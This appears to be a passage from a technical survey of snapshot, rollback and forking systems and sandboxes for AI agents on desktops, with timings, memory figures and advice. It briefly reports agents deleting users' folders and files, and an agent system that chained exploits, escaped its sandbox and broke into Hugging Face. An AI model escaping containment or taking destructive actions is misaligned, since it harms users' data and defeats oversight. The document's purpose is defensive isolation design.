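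CRIU also can't save programs that are running under a debugger. By default, it rejects programs that hold file locks or have connections to processes outside the saved group, though it has options to allow each. Browsers routinely lock their databases, so a desktop snapshot will usually need the file-lock option.

Connections to remote computers don't survive a restore, because the computer at the other end has kept running. DejaView dropped them when it revived a session but kept the connections between programs on the desktop. A web browser could then reconnect, but a remote command-line session reported an error. TClone also drops remote connections and keeps local ones. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents on graphical interfaces, uses CRIU to save running browsers, including the data that web pages hold in memory, and closes their network connections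 on restore.

Reconnecting a revived session to the network can also destroy data. Laadan and colleagues describe a user who revives an old session to read an email that has since been deleted from the mail server. As soon as the mail program reconnects, it may synchronize with the server and delete the old copy too. DejaView therefore started revived sessions with the network off, and the user could turn it back on for individual programs.

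It is also hard to confirm that a restore has worked. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* checks that the restored environment responds and produces a screenshot, and further tests compare screenshots and task results from before and after. The developers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the two states are identical. For example, a restored word processor could look right but fail the next time the user saves.

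### Millisecond rollback in DeltaBox

Some coding agents try many solutions and return to an earlier state after each failure, so even one-second rollbacks add up. Dong and colleagues found that each step changed, on average, only about 12 percent of an agent's program memory and 0.005 percent of its files. DeltaBox is fast because it saves only these changes and keeps recent states ready to run.

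For files, DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can change its layers without unmounting. Each change of layers gets a new number. When a program next uses a file it opened before the change, the kernel compares the numbers and, if the file is out of date, looks it up again in the new layers. New writes always go to the current upper layer, so they can't alter an older snapshot. DeltaBox also shares data in 4-kilobyte blocks, so a small edit no longer copies the whole file.

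DeltaBox saves the memory with fork, the standard Linux operation by which a process copies itself. At each snapshot the agent's process forks, and the copy stays frozen as a template. Forking is quick because the two processes share their memory copy-on-write. To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches the files to the matching layers, and forks the template. The new process continues from just after the snapshot, and the template remains available for the next rollback.

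Every template takes up memory, so DeltaBox can discard old ones. CRIU saves each state to disk in the background, and DeltaBox restores the state from that copy when the template is gone. It then loads memory pages only as the program needs them.

Taking a snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds on average, but the agent didn't have to wait because this happened while the model was generating its reply. Rolling back took an average of 1.86 milliseconds with a template and 9.29 with the CRIU copy.

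These times come from tests on coding agents, not full desktops. The tests used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software projects. A template works only if the agent's process has a single thread and no child processes when the snapshot is taken, because fork doesn't copy the other threads. DeltaBox moves the agent's network connections into a separate process to meet this condition.

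A desktop can't meet it. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a workspace running only the Chromium browser had 168 processes. DeltaBox would have to use CRIU for all of them. The 9.29 milliseconds apply to a much smaller program, so a desktop would almost certainly take longer.

DeltaBox also restores less than a desktop user would need. It restores the agent's process and the project folder, but not other files in the same virtual machine. It still shows that rollback can be nearly instant when little has changed. The same idea could help on a desktop, where an agent's turn may change only one document.

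### What happens when a snapshot is incomplete

Many coding tools save only the conversation with the model, or the conversation and the files. Wu and colleagues tested how well an agent can recover from such a partial save. They took 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, all of which the agent had completed in an earlier run. They caused one failure at a random point in each task and recovered in one of three ways.

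They did this once by replaying the agent's recorded actions and once with a live model, which could detect that something was missing and try to repair it.

| Recovery method | Tasks solved, replay | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

When only the conversation is restored, the agent continues as though its earlier files and programs were still there. A live model can redo some of the lost work, which explains the rise from 6 to 28 percent. Restoring the files as well helps much more in the replay, but running programs are still missing, and more than half the tasks fail.

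The live model did worse than the replay when its files were restored. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed the missing programs and tried to fix the problem, sometimes making things worse. With only 50 tasks, the gap between 48 and 34 percent is seven tasks, so some of it may be chance. Restarting solved everything but increased the median time by 81 percent in the replay and 55 percent with the live model.

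The larger main experiment used 100 tasks for each of three combinations of agent and benchmark, again with one crash per task. Crab recovered correctly in 100 percent of cases, as did a version that saved all files and memory after every turn.

| Agent and benchmark | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
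| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Crab monitors the kernel to see which files and processes a turn has changed, and saves only the kind of state that needs saving. In a test on 2,063 hand-labelled turns, it missed no changes. Its only errors were some unnecessary file snapshots, which add little overhead.

The experiment replayed recorded model replies and used only tasks the agent could already solve. The perfect score therefore shows that the restored environment was good enough for the rest of the recorded work to succeed, but it doesn't show that every detail was the same.

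Saving only the files was enough on SWE-bench because the benchmark scores only the final code change, and the agents rarely left programs running between turns. Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on programs that keep running, and so does a desktop with an open report and a logged-in browser. If the agent only tidies the folder of scans, though, a file snapshot may be enough.

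## Forking a running desktop into isolated branches

A snapshot lets the user return to 10:00, but only one version of the desktop runs at a time. For the agent to tidy the scans while the user keeps writing, the system has to start a second desktop from the 10:00 state without copying gigabytes of memory.

### Why the fork call can't copy a desktop

The Unix fork call, which DeltaBox uses, copies a single process. A desktop runs many processes that depend on their relationships to one another. For example, when a process exits, the kernel notifies its parent, the process that started it.

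Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) point out in *BunshinRL* that if a system called fork separately in each of the browser's processes, every new process would become a child of the process it was copied from. The copy of a tab would then be a child of the original tab instead of the copied browser. If the copied tab crashed, the kernel would notify the original tab, and the copied browser might never detect the crash.

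Fork also copies only one of a program's threads, which is why DeltaBox needs a single-threaded program. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *TimeTravelContainer* that the new process gets a new process ID, although other programs may still refer to it by the old one. They warn that a program with several threads and processes will crash or hang if a system simply makes it call fork.

### Forking a whole virtual machine

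A virtual machine's kernel keeps track of its process tree, so copying the whole machine copies the tree correctly too.

Researchers have forked running virtual machines for two decades. *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* (Vrable, Ma and colleagues, 2005) describes Potemkin, a system built to provide thousands of decoy computers for attackers to break into. Potemkin booted one virtual machine, started its programs and froze it as a reference. Each decoy was a copy-on-write clone of the reference and could answer its first network message after 521 milliseconds.

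Potemkin's reference machine had 128 megabytes of memory, but 116 clones of it used 98 megabytes in total, less than one megabyte each. Those clones were running an empty loop. A clone that served a single web page changed 2.7 megabytes of memory. Because every clone started from the same prepared machine, Potemkin couldn't copy a session in the middle of a task.

*SnowFlock* (Lagar-Cavilla, Whitney and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that forked a running virtual machine into clones on other computers. The system briefly suspended the machine and wrote a description of about one megabyte, mostly the tables that show where each program's memory is. It sent the description to the other computers, which each started a clone. The clones had almost no memory contents at first and fetched pages from the original as they needed them. Forking a machine with 1 gigabyte of memory generally took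 600 to 800 milliseconds, whether SnowFlock made two clones or 32.

SnowFlock's clones were for short calculations. Each sent its result to the original machine and then disappeared along with its disk, so there was no way to commit a clone's changes as a whole. Both systems also needed a modified version of Xen, which runs virtual machines, and a version of Linux adapted to it.

### How TClone builds a branch

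TClone, which appeared in May 2026, forks a desktop inside a container. The container uses the host's kernel, so TClone doesn't have to copy a kernel for each branch, but it must rebuild the process tree.

TClone briefly freezes the workspace while a modified version of CRIU records the processes and their relationships. It then creates a second container beside the first and rebuilds the process tree there. Each container has its own process numbers, so a copied program can keep its number while the original is still using the same one.

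The new processes share the originals' memory copy-on-write. Fork normally sets up this sharing between a parent and its child, but TClone needs it between processes in separate containers, so it uses a kernel module, which is code added to the running kernel.

Memory that programs use to exchange data can't be shared this way because, by design, each program's writes are visible to the others. If two branches used the same memory, the agent's browser could alter the user's browser. TClone therefore gives each branch its own. It also connects memory that mirrors a file to the branch's version of that file.

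The branch can now run, but rolling it back later requires a saved copy of its starting point, which is slow to write to disk. During the freeze, TClone therefore uses the ordinary fork call to copy every process, and it keeps these copies, called snapshot holders, frozen. They have the wrong parent processes, but this doesn't matter because they never run. They preserve the memory as it was at 10:00 while a background program writes it to disk, and TClone then removes them.

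Until the write finishes, the snapshot exists only in memory, so a power cut would destroy it. The released software can wait for the write to finish before returning the branch, which is safer if the agent is about to do something risky. According to the project page by Huang and colleagues, however, the fork command doesn't save the memory to disk by default.

Forking a desktop can also duplicate data in the page cache, where Linux keeps recently read file data in memory. Btrfs lets the original desktop and the branch share a file's blocks on disk, but Linux treats the two versions as separate files and caches each one. If both desktops open the same 300-megabyte scan, its data can take up 600 megabytes of memory.

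TClone's modified kernel can share these cached pages too. A branch looks for a page in its own cache, then in a read-only layer it shares with the original, and only then on disk. The kernel shares pages on demand, so it does no work for pages the branch never uses. Before adding a page to the shared layer, it checks that both versions of the file still use the same disk blocks. Without that check, if the user saved the report just after the fork, the agent could see the new text in its supposedly independent copy.

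Each branch keeps the desktop's windows and clipboard because the display server is inside the container. It also keeps the connections between programs on the desktop. Each branch has its own internal network, so two copies of the same database can use the same port number (the number other programs use to find it).

TClone closes the branch's connections to outside servers. If two desktops used the same connection, the server couldn't distinguish between them or determine the order in which to handle their messages. The branch has to reconnect, and a program in it might then restart an upload that was in progress when the desktop was forked, sending the file a second time. To prevent this, the system can restrict the branch's network access before the branch starts running.

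### How long a fork takes

Huang and colleagues say on the project page that TClone forks a running container "in milliseconds", but making several branches took much longer in their measurements. On a desktop PC with 32 gigabytes of memory, TClone made 16 clones in about 10 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per clone, while CRIU took more than 50 seconds. A single fork could take longer than this average because TClone does some of the work once for the whole set.

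CRIU spends most of the remaining time collecting information about each process, and this work grows with the total number of processes across all desktops. The 168-process Chromium workspace and sixteen clones of it would have 2,856 processes.

The researchers found which parts of the design save time by making four branches of the Chromium workspace, first with ordinary CRIU and then with improvements added one at a time.

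| Version | What a new branch has to wait for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CRIU | A full save to disk, then its turn to be restored |
| Restores all four branches in parallel | The save, then copying the memory |
| Also copies memory during the save | Whichever of the two takes longer |
| Also shares memory instead of copying it | The save |
| Also saves in the background (TClone) | Mainly the rebuilding of its processes |

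Sharing memory and saving in the background made the biggest difference. Without sharing, each branch would have had to copy about 2 gigabytes.

The "low latency" in the TClone paper's title is therefore fair in comparison with CRIU, but a fork still takes a few seconds. In the example, the agent needs one branch for twenty minutes of work, so that delay hardly matters. The user can also resume typing as soon as the freeze ends, while TClone finishes the branch. But an agent that made 16 branches in each of 20 turns would wait more than three minutes for them in total. Even with such delays included, whole tasks ran up to 1.5 times as fast with TClone as with CRIU.

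### How BunshinFork and AgentENV use memory

TClone also needed less memory than CRIU, about 9 gigabytes at 16 clones compared with about 14. In November, the same group described BunshinFork, a related system that supplies desktops for training agents. It rebuilds processes and shares program memory in much the same way as TClone but handles files differently.

BunshinFork takes a read-only Btrfs snapshot during the freeze and gives each branch an OverlayFS layer for its own changes. All the branches read the same underlying files, so Linux can keep one copy of the data in its page cache. This provides much of the benefit of TClone's shared cache using standard Linux features.

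It also means that a small edit to a large scan copies the whole file again. When someone forks a branch again, BunshinFork copies the branch's layer so that both copies share disk blocks. This should avoid the long chains of layers that slow reads.

Huang and colleagues compared BunshinFork with CRIU and AgentENV by forking a desktop from the OSWorld benchmark. AgentENV is an open-source platform that Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi K3 model. It runs each environment in a microVM, a minimal, fast-starting virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, according to the magazine Open Source For You.

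| System | Total memory with 16 forks | Added by each fork |
|---|---|---|
| BunshinFork | 10.0 GB | About 0.5 GB |
| AgentENV | 12.3 GB | About 0.5 GB |
| CRIU | 17.8 GB | About 1.0 GB |

CRIU uses the most memory because every restored desktop has a private copy of its programs' memory. AgentENV's forks share memory, so each one adds about as much as a BunshinFork branch. But AgentENV needs more memory to begin with, and its total was 1.5 to 2.8 gigabytes higher than BunshinFork's at every number of forks. One reason is that each microVM's kernel has records that it can't share.

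Guo and colleagues, however, list AgentENV among systems without copy-on-write sharing in memory, because it writes the machine's memory to storage when it forks. Both accounts could be right if the forks then share the saved memory. In any case, 16 forks that each had a full private copy of the memory would need more than 12.3 gigabytes.

Half a gigabyte per branch is still hundreds of times what a Potemkin clone used. A desktop has a display that changes constantly, and BunshinFork keeps a separate picture of it for each branch. The kernel also has to keep records for many more processes.

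### How many branches fit in 24 gigabytes

Suppose the user's PC has 32 gigabytes of memory, of which 24 are available for the original desktop and its branches. With BunshinFork, 16 branches at 0.5 gigabytes each account for 8 of the 10 gigabytes measured, so the original takes up about 2. That leaves 22 gigabytes, enough for 44 branches at 0.5 gigabytes each or 22 at 1.0. By the same calculation, the original takes up about 4.3 gigabytes with AgentENV, which leaves room for 39 branches.

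These numbers apply to branches that change very little. If each branch overwrote another half gigabyte of its inherited memory, a BunshinFork branch would use 1.0 gigabyte and only 22 would fit. CRIU's branches wouldn't grow because they already have private copies of that memory, so sharing would no longer save memory. Opening a new program increases memory use under either system.

Guo and colleagues measured how much the memory used by branches can grow in a commercial chip-design program. On the larger of two designs, six branches used 14.0 gigabytes just after the fork, 72 percent less than the 50.1 used by six separate copies. After each branch had run some checks and made three edits, the branches used 40.9 gigabytes and the separate copies 62.4, a saving of 34 percent. A PC with 24 gigabytes available could have started all six branches and then run out of memory partway through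 the work.

On the smaller design, the saving fell only from 70 to 56 percent. Editing a report probably changes less memory than either chip design. *BunshinRL* also found that desktops working on the same task still had a lot of identical memory after ten steps. Even so, it makes sense to measure a few branches at the end of a typical task before deciding how many to allow.

Guo and colleagues' TimeTravelContainer can pause an idle branch, or write its private pages to disk to free memory. When the branch resumes, its programs start immediately, and the system loads pages as the programs need them. A PC could then keep more branches than it can run at once.

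With 44 active branches, the processor would probably be the limit anyway. An OSWorld desktop running Chrome has about 40 processes, so the branches and the original would together have about 1,800.

### What the computer has to support

TClone's code is now public, but installing it means replacing the computer's Linux kernel and adding several kernel modules. It also requires administrator rights, a Btrfs disk and an Intel or AMD processor. Huang and colleagues warn on the project page that the remains of crashed clones can build up until new forks time out.

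The page's sample command also turns off two standard Linux protections, one that limits which system calls a program can make and one that limits its access to files and other resources. The resulting branches are separate from each other but less isolated from the host than an ordinary container. TClone's design includes security profiles that could restore such limits.

TimeTravelContainer avoids changing the kernel by using gVisor, a Google program that does the work of a Linux kernel inside an ordinary process. Programs send their requests to gVisor, which keeps its own records of their processes, memory, files and connections. Forking the container means copying these records and sharing the memory, and neither requires administrator rights.

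The system runs on Linux, on Macs with Apple processors, and on Windows through its built-in Linux environment. On all three it forks only Linux programs, so it couldn't copy a report already open in the Mac or Windows version of Word.

Forking the chip-design program took 1.03 seconds for the smaller design and 3.01 for the larger. Saving the work, starting a new copy of the program and loading the work into it took 86.5 and 185.7 seconds. Guo and colleagues say the system can fork graphical environments, including a running copy of Android, but they didn't test an office desktop.

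Other systems branch less than a whole desktop. BranchFS branches only files. Waypoint, from Columbia University's DAPLab, copies command-line sessions, and support for graphical programs was still on its roadmap in June. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) reports a difficulty similar to the one with display servers. A command shell depends on the terminal it is attached to, so a system has to restore both. DAPLab tested one system that saved only files and another that saved files and program memory but lost the terminal session. Agents did worse with the second, partly because its saves were slower and partly because the missing terminal confused them.

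*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes how several environments can share a running application instead of copying it, while each keeps its own copy of the data that can change. This saves resources during training, when developers know in advance which programs the agent will use. The method depends on knowing everything each application can change, and the system uses private copies wherever it can't establish that sharing is safe. A user's desktop may contain any program, though, and one overlooked setting could let the agent's changes reach the user's copy.

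## Choosing between virtual machines, containers and checkpoint tools

Most of the systems that fork a running desktop need Linux, and some need a modified kernel. The person with the folder of scans probably has a Windows PC or a Mac, so they have to choose among simpler arrangements. Four questions narrow the choice:

1. How strong is the wall between the agent and everything the user wants to protect?
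2. What state comes back after a rollback: the files, the running programs or the whole desktop?
3. How long do saving and restoring take? A minute is tolerable once before a task, but not after every turn.
4. Does the arrangement run on the user's operating system, with the programs the task needs?

Windows or Mac users can save time by starting with the last question, which rules out the most options. The times in this table are rough because they depend on how much data the system has to save.

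| Arrangement | Wall around the agent | What can come back | Time to restore | Windows and macOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | File permissions, same kernel | Nothing, unless another tool saves the files | Depends on that tool | Both |
| Container | Private view of files and processes, same kernel | Files, and programs too with CRIU | Seconds | Linux containers need a Linux virtual machine |
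| MicroVM | Own kernel | Files and memory, if the product saves them | Under a second to several seconds | Several for macOS, mostly for command-line agents |
| Full virtual machine | Own kernel | The whole desktop | Seconds to a minute | Both |
| Second PC | Separate hardware | Whatever its backup software saved | Minutes to hours | Both |
| Cloud desktop | The provider's hardware | Depends on the provider | Seconds to minutes | Any computer with a browser |

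A second PC provides the strongest isolation on this list, but it is usually on the same home network as the main PC, and its browser may be logged in to the same accounts.

### What sharing a kernel means

When a program in a container opens a file or reaches the network, the host's kernel checks the request against the container's limits. If a flaw lets the program take over the kernel, the program can bypass those limits and reach the user's own files and every other container on the computer.

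In a virtual machine, the agent's programs send their requests to the machine's own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls the virtual machine and whatever the user has put in it. To reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the program that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, relies on this argument and points out that Amazon runs cloud customers' code in microVMs for the same reason.

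Amazon's microVMs use Firecracker, which emulates only a few hardware devices and so has fewer places for a flaw. Firecracker machines start in a few hundred milliseconds or less, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes another microVM system for agents. gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It handles many of the programs' system calls itself, but it slows the programs down.

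A careless agent rarely tries to break out of a container or virtual machine. When GPT-5.6 deleted users' personal folders, it used permissions it already had. A container without access to those folders would have prevented the deletions just as effectively as a virtual machine.

A hijacked agent is more dangerous because the attacker can direct it to look for a way out, though an agent may also look for one without an attacker. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A separate kernel is therefore worth having whenever an agent runs commands and reads material from strangers.

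Sandboxes that rely on written rules are harder to rank by how well they isolate programs. With macOS's Seatbelt, the kernel refuses any request that a policy forbids. Programs in Seatbelt share the host's kernel, as containers do. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the comparison depends on which attacks the user expects.

Even strong isolation doesn't protect data the user shares with the agent. If the user shares the whole Documents folder with a virtual machine, the agent can delete the files in it. If the machine also has open internet access, a hijacked agent can upload them. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* similarly warns that isolation in cloud sessions limits where Claude's code runs, but Claude can still read email and act through the user's connected apps.

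In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 percent of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's own contacts, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, so the true figure could be quite different. Respondents' complaints included difficult setup and awkward file sharing. A simpler sandbox is safer than a virtual machine for someone who would give up on configuring the virtual machine and run the agent unprotected.

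### Options on Windows

CRIU and the systems built on it, including TClone, DeltaBox and Waypoint, work only on Linux. A Windows or Mac user can run CRIU in a Linux virtual machine, but it can save only the Linux programs running there, not Word running on the user's own desktop.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the Windows agent workspace, then in preview, which gives each agent its own account and a desktop session separate from the user's. The agent can click through programs there while the user keeps working. Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft also commits to defending the workspace's security boundaries.

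But with permission, the agent can read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. If the scans are in Documents, the agent works on the originals, and a separate account doesn't keep earlier versions of them.

A newer feature, Microsoft Execution Containers, restricts agents more precisely. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list whatever the agent tries. In an example from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent may change a website's code and read, but not change, the production server's settings. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that the feature became generally available in October.

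Despite the name, an "execution container" may be only a restricted process or a separate session. In June, Microsoft was still planning to add microVMs and Linux containers, according to InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026). Anyone relying on the feature to protect against a hijacked agent needs to know which kind their agent uses. The restrictions also don't save a state to roll back to.

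Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own kernel. It opens a fresh Windows desktop and erases it when the user closes it, so it can only roll back to an empty desktop. Home editions of Windows don't include it. A full virtual machine in a program such as VirtualBox also works on Home editions and can return to a snapshot taken halfway through a task.

### Options on macOS

Prasakis compared SideKernel with 21 other sandboxes. Four of them are open-source microVM systems that run directly on a Mac and are meant for command-line coding agents: SmolVM, Microsandbox, Shuru and VibeBox. Docker Sandboxes works in much the same way but isn't open source. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest on 23 features related to the survey's complaints, but Prasakis built SideKernel and also ran the tests.

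Container sandboxes can run on a Mac too, but only inside a Linux virtual machine supplied by Docker Desktop or a similar program. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't immediately expose macOS, though any Mac folders the user has shared with the containers are still exposed.

Most of these products give the agent only a command line. CUA, an open-source sandbox for agents that use a graphical interface, starts full macOS virtual machines. Prasakis calls CUA heavy, but it can run Mac programs, which a Linux microVM can't.

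### How Codex and Claude Cowork isolate an agent

Codex confines commands with tools the operating system provides, such as Seatbelt on a Mac, according to OpenAI. Windows had nothing suitable, so OpenAI built its own sandbox. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the team rejected AppContainer, the standard Windows sandbox for apps, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent may need almost any tool. The team also rejected Windows Sandbox because it would have put Codex on an empty desktop, away from the user's project and tools.

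The resulting sandbox creates two extra Windows accounts and runs each command under one of them. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one account. Wiesen and colleagues had first tried to block the network without administrator rights, mainly by giving programs a proxy address that led nowhere. Programs could ignore that setting, so the team used the firewall instead.

Commands can write only in the project folder and any other folders the user has listed. They can't write to the project's .git folder, where Git keeps its history. A similar rule might have saved the Git history of the developer who lost 48,218 files to another company's agent. The sandbox accounts can still read most of what the user can.

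These limits cover commands and direct file edits, but not clicks in other programs. When Codex operates the screen, it works in the user's real applications and in websites where the user is already signed in. It asks permission for each application first. OpenAI doesn't let it operate terminal programs this way because it could use them to get around the sandbox. Changes made through an application may not appear in Codex's review pane until the application saves them to a file the project tracks. This feature came first to macOS and had reached Windows by June, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026).

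If Codex carries out the example task, the sandbox limits where it can move the scans with commands, but not what it can do to the report in the word processor.

The virtual machine in the local version of Claude Cowork confines commands, but not edits to connected folders or clicks in the user's own applications. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* notes that Claude can still edit files when the virtual machine fails to start. According to Anthropic, even the cloud version accesses the user's computer when it needs a local file or browser.

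Users of either product have to use the same virtual machine for the agent and the programs it will operate if they want to isolate the agent's control of the screen as well as its commands.

### What current rewind features restore

Many agent products have an undo, rewind or checkpoint feature, but you can't tell from the name how much it restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and divided them into three groups by what they restore: only the agent's record of its conversation and progress, the project's files, or a whole environment with its running programs.

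The table covers examples from all three groups, along with Docker's agent, described in Docker's *Snapshots*, and two tools from Columbia University's DAPLab.

| Product | What it restores | When it saves | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps, once enabled | No files or programs |
| Cline | Project files, conversation history or both | After file changes and commands, by default | No running programs |
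| Hermes | Project files and the latest conversation turn | Before file changes and commands it recognizes as destructive, once enabled | Skips files over 10 MB; keeps 20 checkpoints per project |
| Docker's agent | Files in the working directory | When files change during a turn, once enabled | Git projects only; skips ignored files and new files over 2 MB |
| E2B | All files, memory and running programs in a cloud sandbox | When the developer's code requests it | Restores into a new sandbox |
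| Waypoint | Files, programs, memory and the command-line session | On request | No graphical programs yet |
| StateFork | Depends on the tool underneath | On request | Those of the tool underneath |

LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, would not bring back any of the deleted scans. It also reruns the later steps after a rollback, so a step that emailed the report to a client could send it again.

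Docker's agent would save nothing in the example, because an ordinary folder of scans isn't a Git project. Hermes would not save a 300-megabyte scan, because the file exceeds Hermes's size limit. Cline, a coding assistant that works inside a code editor, could restore the scans if the user had opened the folder as its workspace. None of these products would restore the unsaved paragraph.

Cline can also restore the files and the conversation separately, which is flexible but can leave the conversation out of step with the files. Wu, Li and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that the project is clean. If a rollback brings back the infected files but keeps the conversation, the agent may release the malware as safe. Similarly, the agent could treat the report's figures as checked after a rollback has replaced the ones it checked.

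E2B restores much more, but only inside its own cloud sandboxes, so it does not capture a word processor running on the user's PC. A developer can use one snapshot to roll back an environment or to fork it by starting several new sandboxes.

### Waypoint and StateFork

Many coding agents run a series of commands in the same command-line session. Later commands depend on the current folder, earlier settings and programs still running in the background. Docker's commit feature saves the files but loses all of these. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) describes a system that keeps them. The system uses OverlayFS for files, CRIU for programs and a command-line session that survives the restore.

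StateFork gives an agent the same basic commands for creating, saving and restoring an environment, whichever underlying tool the developer chooses. The options are Docker, Podman (a similar container program), CRIU, Podman with CRIU, Firecracker, gVisor and Waypoint. The shared commands make the tools easier to compare, but what a restore brings back depends on the tool. With Docker, it brings back only files.

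DAPLab used StateFork to test several of these tools on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. An agent that started from scratch 20 times and kept its best result solved fewer than 30 percent of the tasks after more than two hours. An agent that saved promising states with Waypoint and continued searching from them reached the same level in under ten minutes and then passed it. With Docker, the same search did only about as well as the 20 fresh starts, because each restore lost the running programs.

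Waypoint's developers ran this test, and it involved no desktop programs. Still, it suggests that missing state can cancel out the benefit of searching, which is a good reason to establish what each tool restores before comparing speeds.

### The Columbia benchmark

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues, also at Columbia, timed six ways of saving and restoring an environment. They changed up to 2 gigabytes of memory or files and measured the total time for one save and one restore. The table gives these times in seconds.

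| Mechanism | What it saves | No changes | 2 GB of memory | 2 GB of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Programs and memory | 0.060 | 1.445 | Not saved |
| Docker | Files | 0.416 | Not saved | 6.915 |
| Podman | Files | 0.835 | Not saved | 12.914 |
| Podman with CRIU | Both | 1.657 | 18.154 | 26.648 |
| checkpoint-lite, now Waypoint | Both | 0.418 | 1.757 | 4.622 |
| Amazon cloud virtual machine | Machine image | 353 | Not tested | Not tested |

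CRIU took about 0.7 seconds per gigabyte of memory. At that rate, programs using 8 gigabytes would take between five and six seconds. A desktop would probably take longer because it runs many processes.

Podman took ten times as long as checkpoint-lite to save and restore 2 gigabytes of memory. Both use CRIU, so most of the delay must come from how Podman handles the checkpoint, and other CRIU-based tools won't necessarily be as slow.

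The cloud machine took almost six minutes even with no changed data. Xu and colleagues explain that Amazon didn't design the service for repeated restoring. The delay isn't typical of virtual machines, since SnowFlock could already fork them in under a second in 2009.

### Timings for E2B and CubeSandbox

Dong and colleagues, who built DeltaBox, measured it alongside two current virtual-machine systems, E2B and CubeSandbox. They installed those two on a 96-core server and replayed SWE-bench coding tasks in which an agent repeatedly returned to earlier states. They also tested a simpler combination that saved programs with CRIU and copied files separately.

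| System | Average save | Average restore | Separate kernel for each branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | Yes |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms | No |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms | No |

E2B and CubeSandbox spent more than half of each restore waiting for the agent's program to respond after the machine had resumed. Faster disks would not shorten this wait much. Saving was slow because they had to record the machine's memory, which took 84 percent of CubeSandbox's save time.

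Both systems saved only what had changed since the previous snapshot, which kept the times near one second. Dong and colleagues also cite E2B's own figure of about four seconds per gigabyte for saving a machine. At that rate, saving a desktop with 8 gigabytes of memory would take about half a minute.

DeltaBox is fast partly because its isolation is weaker. All the branches of a task run in one virtual machine and share its kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel from one branch could reach the others. That risk is usually acceptable when the branches are attempts at one user's task, but sharing a kernel would be a poor way to separate two customers.

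### Why the timings don't form one ranking

E2B's average save and restore times add up to 1.497 seconds, slightly more than CRIU's 1.445 in the Columbia benchmark. The figures are close only by coincidence, because CRIU's covers 2 gigabytes of memory and no files, while E2B's covers the changes to a whole virtual machine between two steps of a coding task.

The servers also differed. Xu and colleagues used one with 56 processor cores, Dong and colleagues used one with 96, and the cloud machine ran on Amazon's hardware.

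Each group was also comparing its own system with alternatives. Xu and colleagues built checkpoint-lite, and Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox. Researchers know how to get the best out of their own software and may miss settings that would speed up a rival's. Comparisons within one table are still more reliable than comparisons between the two, because the systems at least did similar work on similar hardware. (The cloud machine is the exception.)

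Neither group timed an office desktop with a browser, a word processor and a display server, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long a desktop would take. Local systems that save changes can take about a second or less, full memory saves can take several seconds per gigabyte, and recreating a cloud machine can take minutes.

### Recommendations for three kinds of user

A home user who wants the best protection should run the agent in a full virtual machine with its own desktop, using a program such as VirtualBox or Parallels. The user copies the scans and the report into the virtual machine, takes a snapshot, lets the agent work, then checks the results and copies them out. The virtual machine has a separate kernel, can restore the whole desktop, and runs ordinary Windows or Mac programs. Its snapshots are slow, but this hardly matters if the user takes one per task. The user's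 existing desktop, where the report is already open, stays outside the virtual machine.

Many home users won't want to maintain a second desktop. They can instead give the agent a copy of the folder and keep the original where the agent can't change it, with version history on a service such as Dropbox. The copy must not contain links back to the original, since such a link may have caused the loss of the 48,218 files. This is enough for tidying scans, but it gives much less protection against a hijacked agent, which could use the rest of the user's account.

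A developer should run a command-line agent in a microVM with its own copy of the project. On a Mac, Docker Sandboxes or one of the open-source alternatives will do. The developer should also keep the project's history on a server where the agent's login can't delete it. Cline's file checkpoints are convenient for undoing code changes, but work that depends on live server processes or a long command-line session needs a tool like Waypoint, on Linux or in a Linux virtual machine. For small edits to trusted code, the normal Codex sandbox is reasonable, provided the developer doesn't switch to full access when the approval requests become annoying.

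An operator of many agents should give each customer's work at least one virtual machine of its own. E2B is a sensible starting point for command-line agents because it restores files and running programs together. If the operator needs thousands of quick rollbacks, branches of the same task can share a machine, as in DeltaBox. For graphical Linux desktops, AgentENV gives each branch its own kernel. It used only a few gigabytes more than BunshinFork in the memory test.

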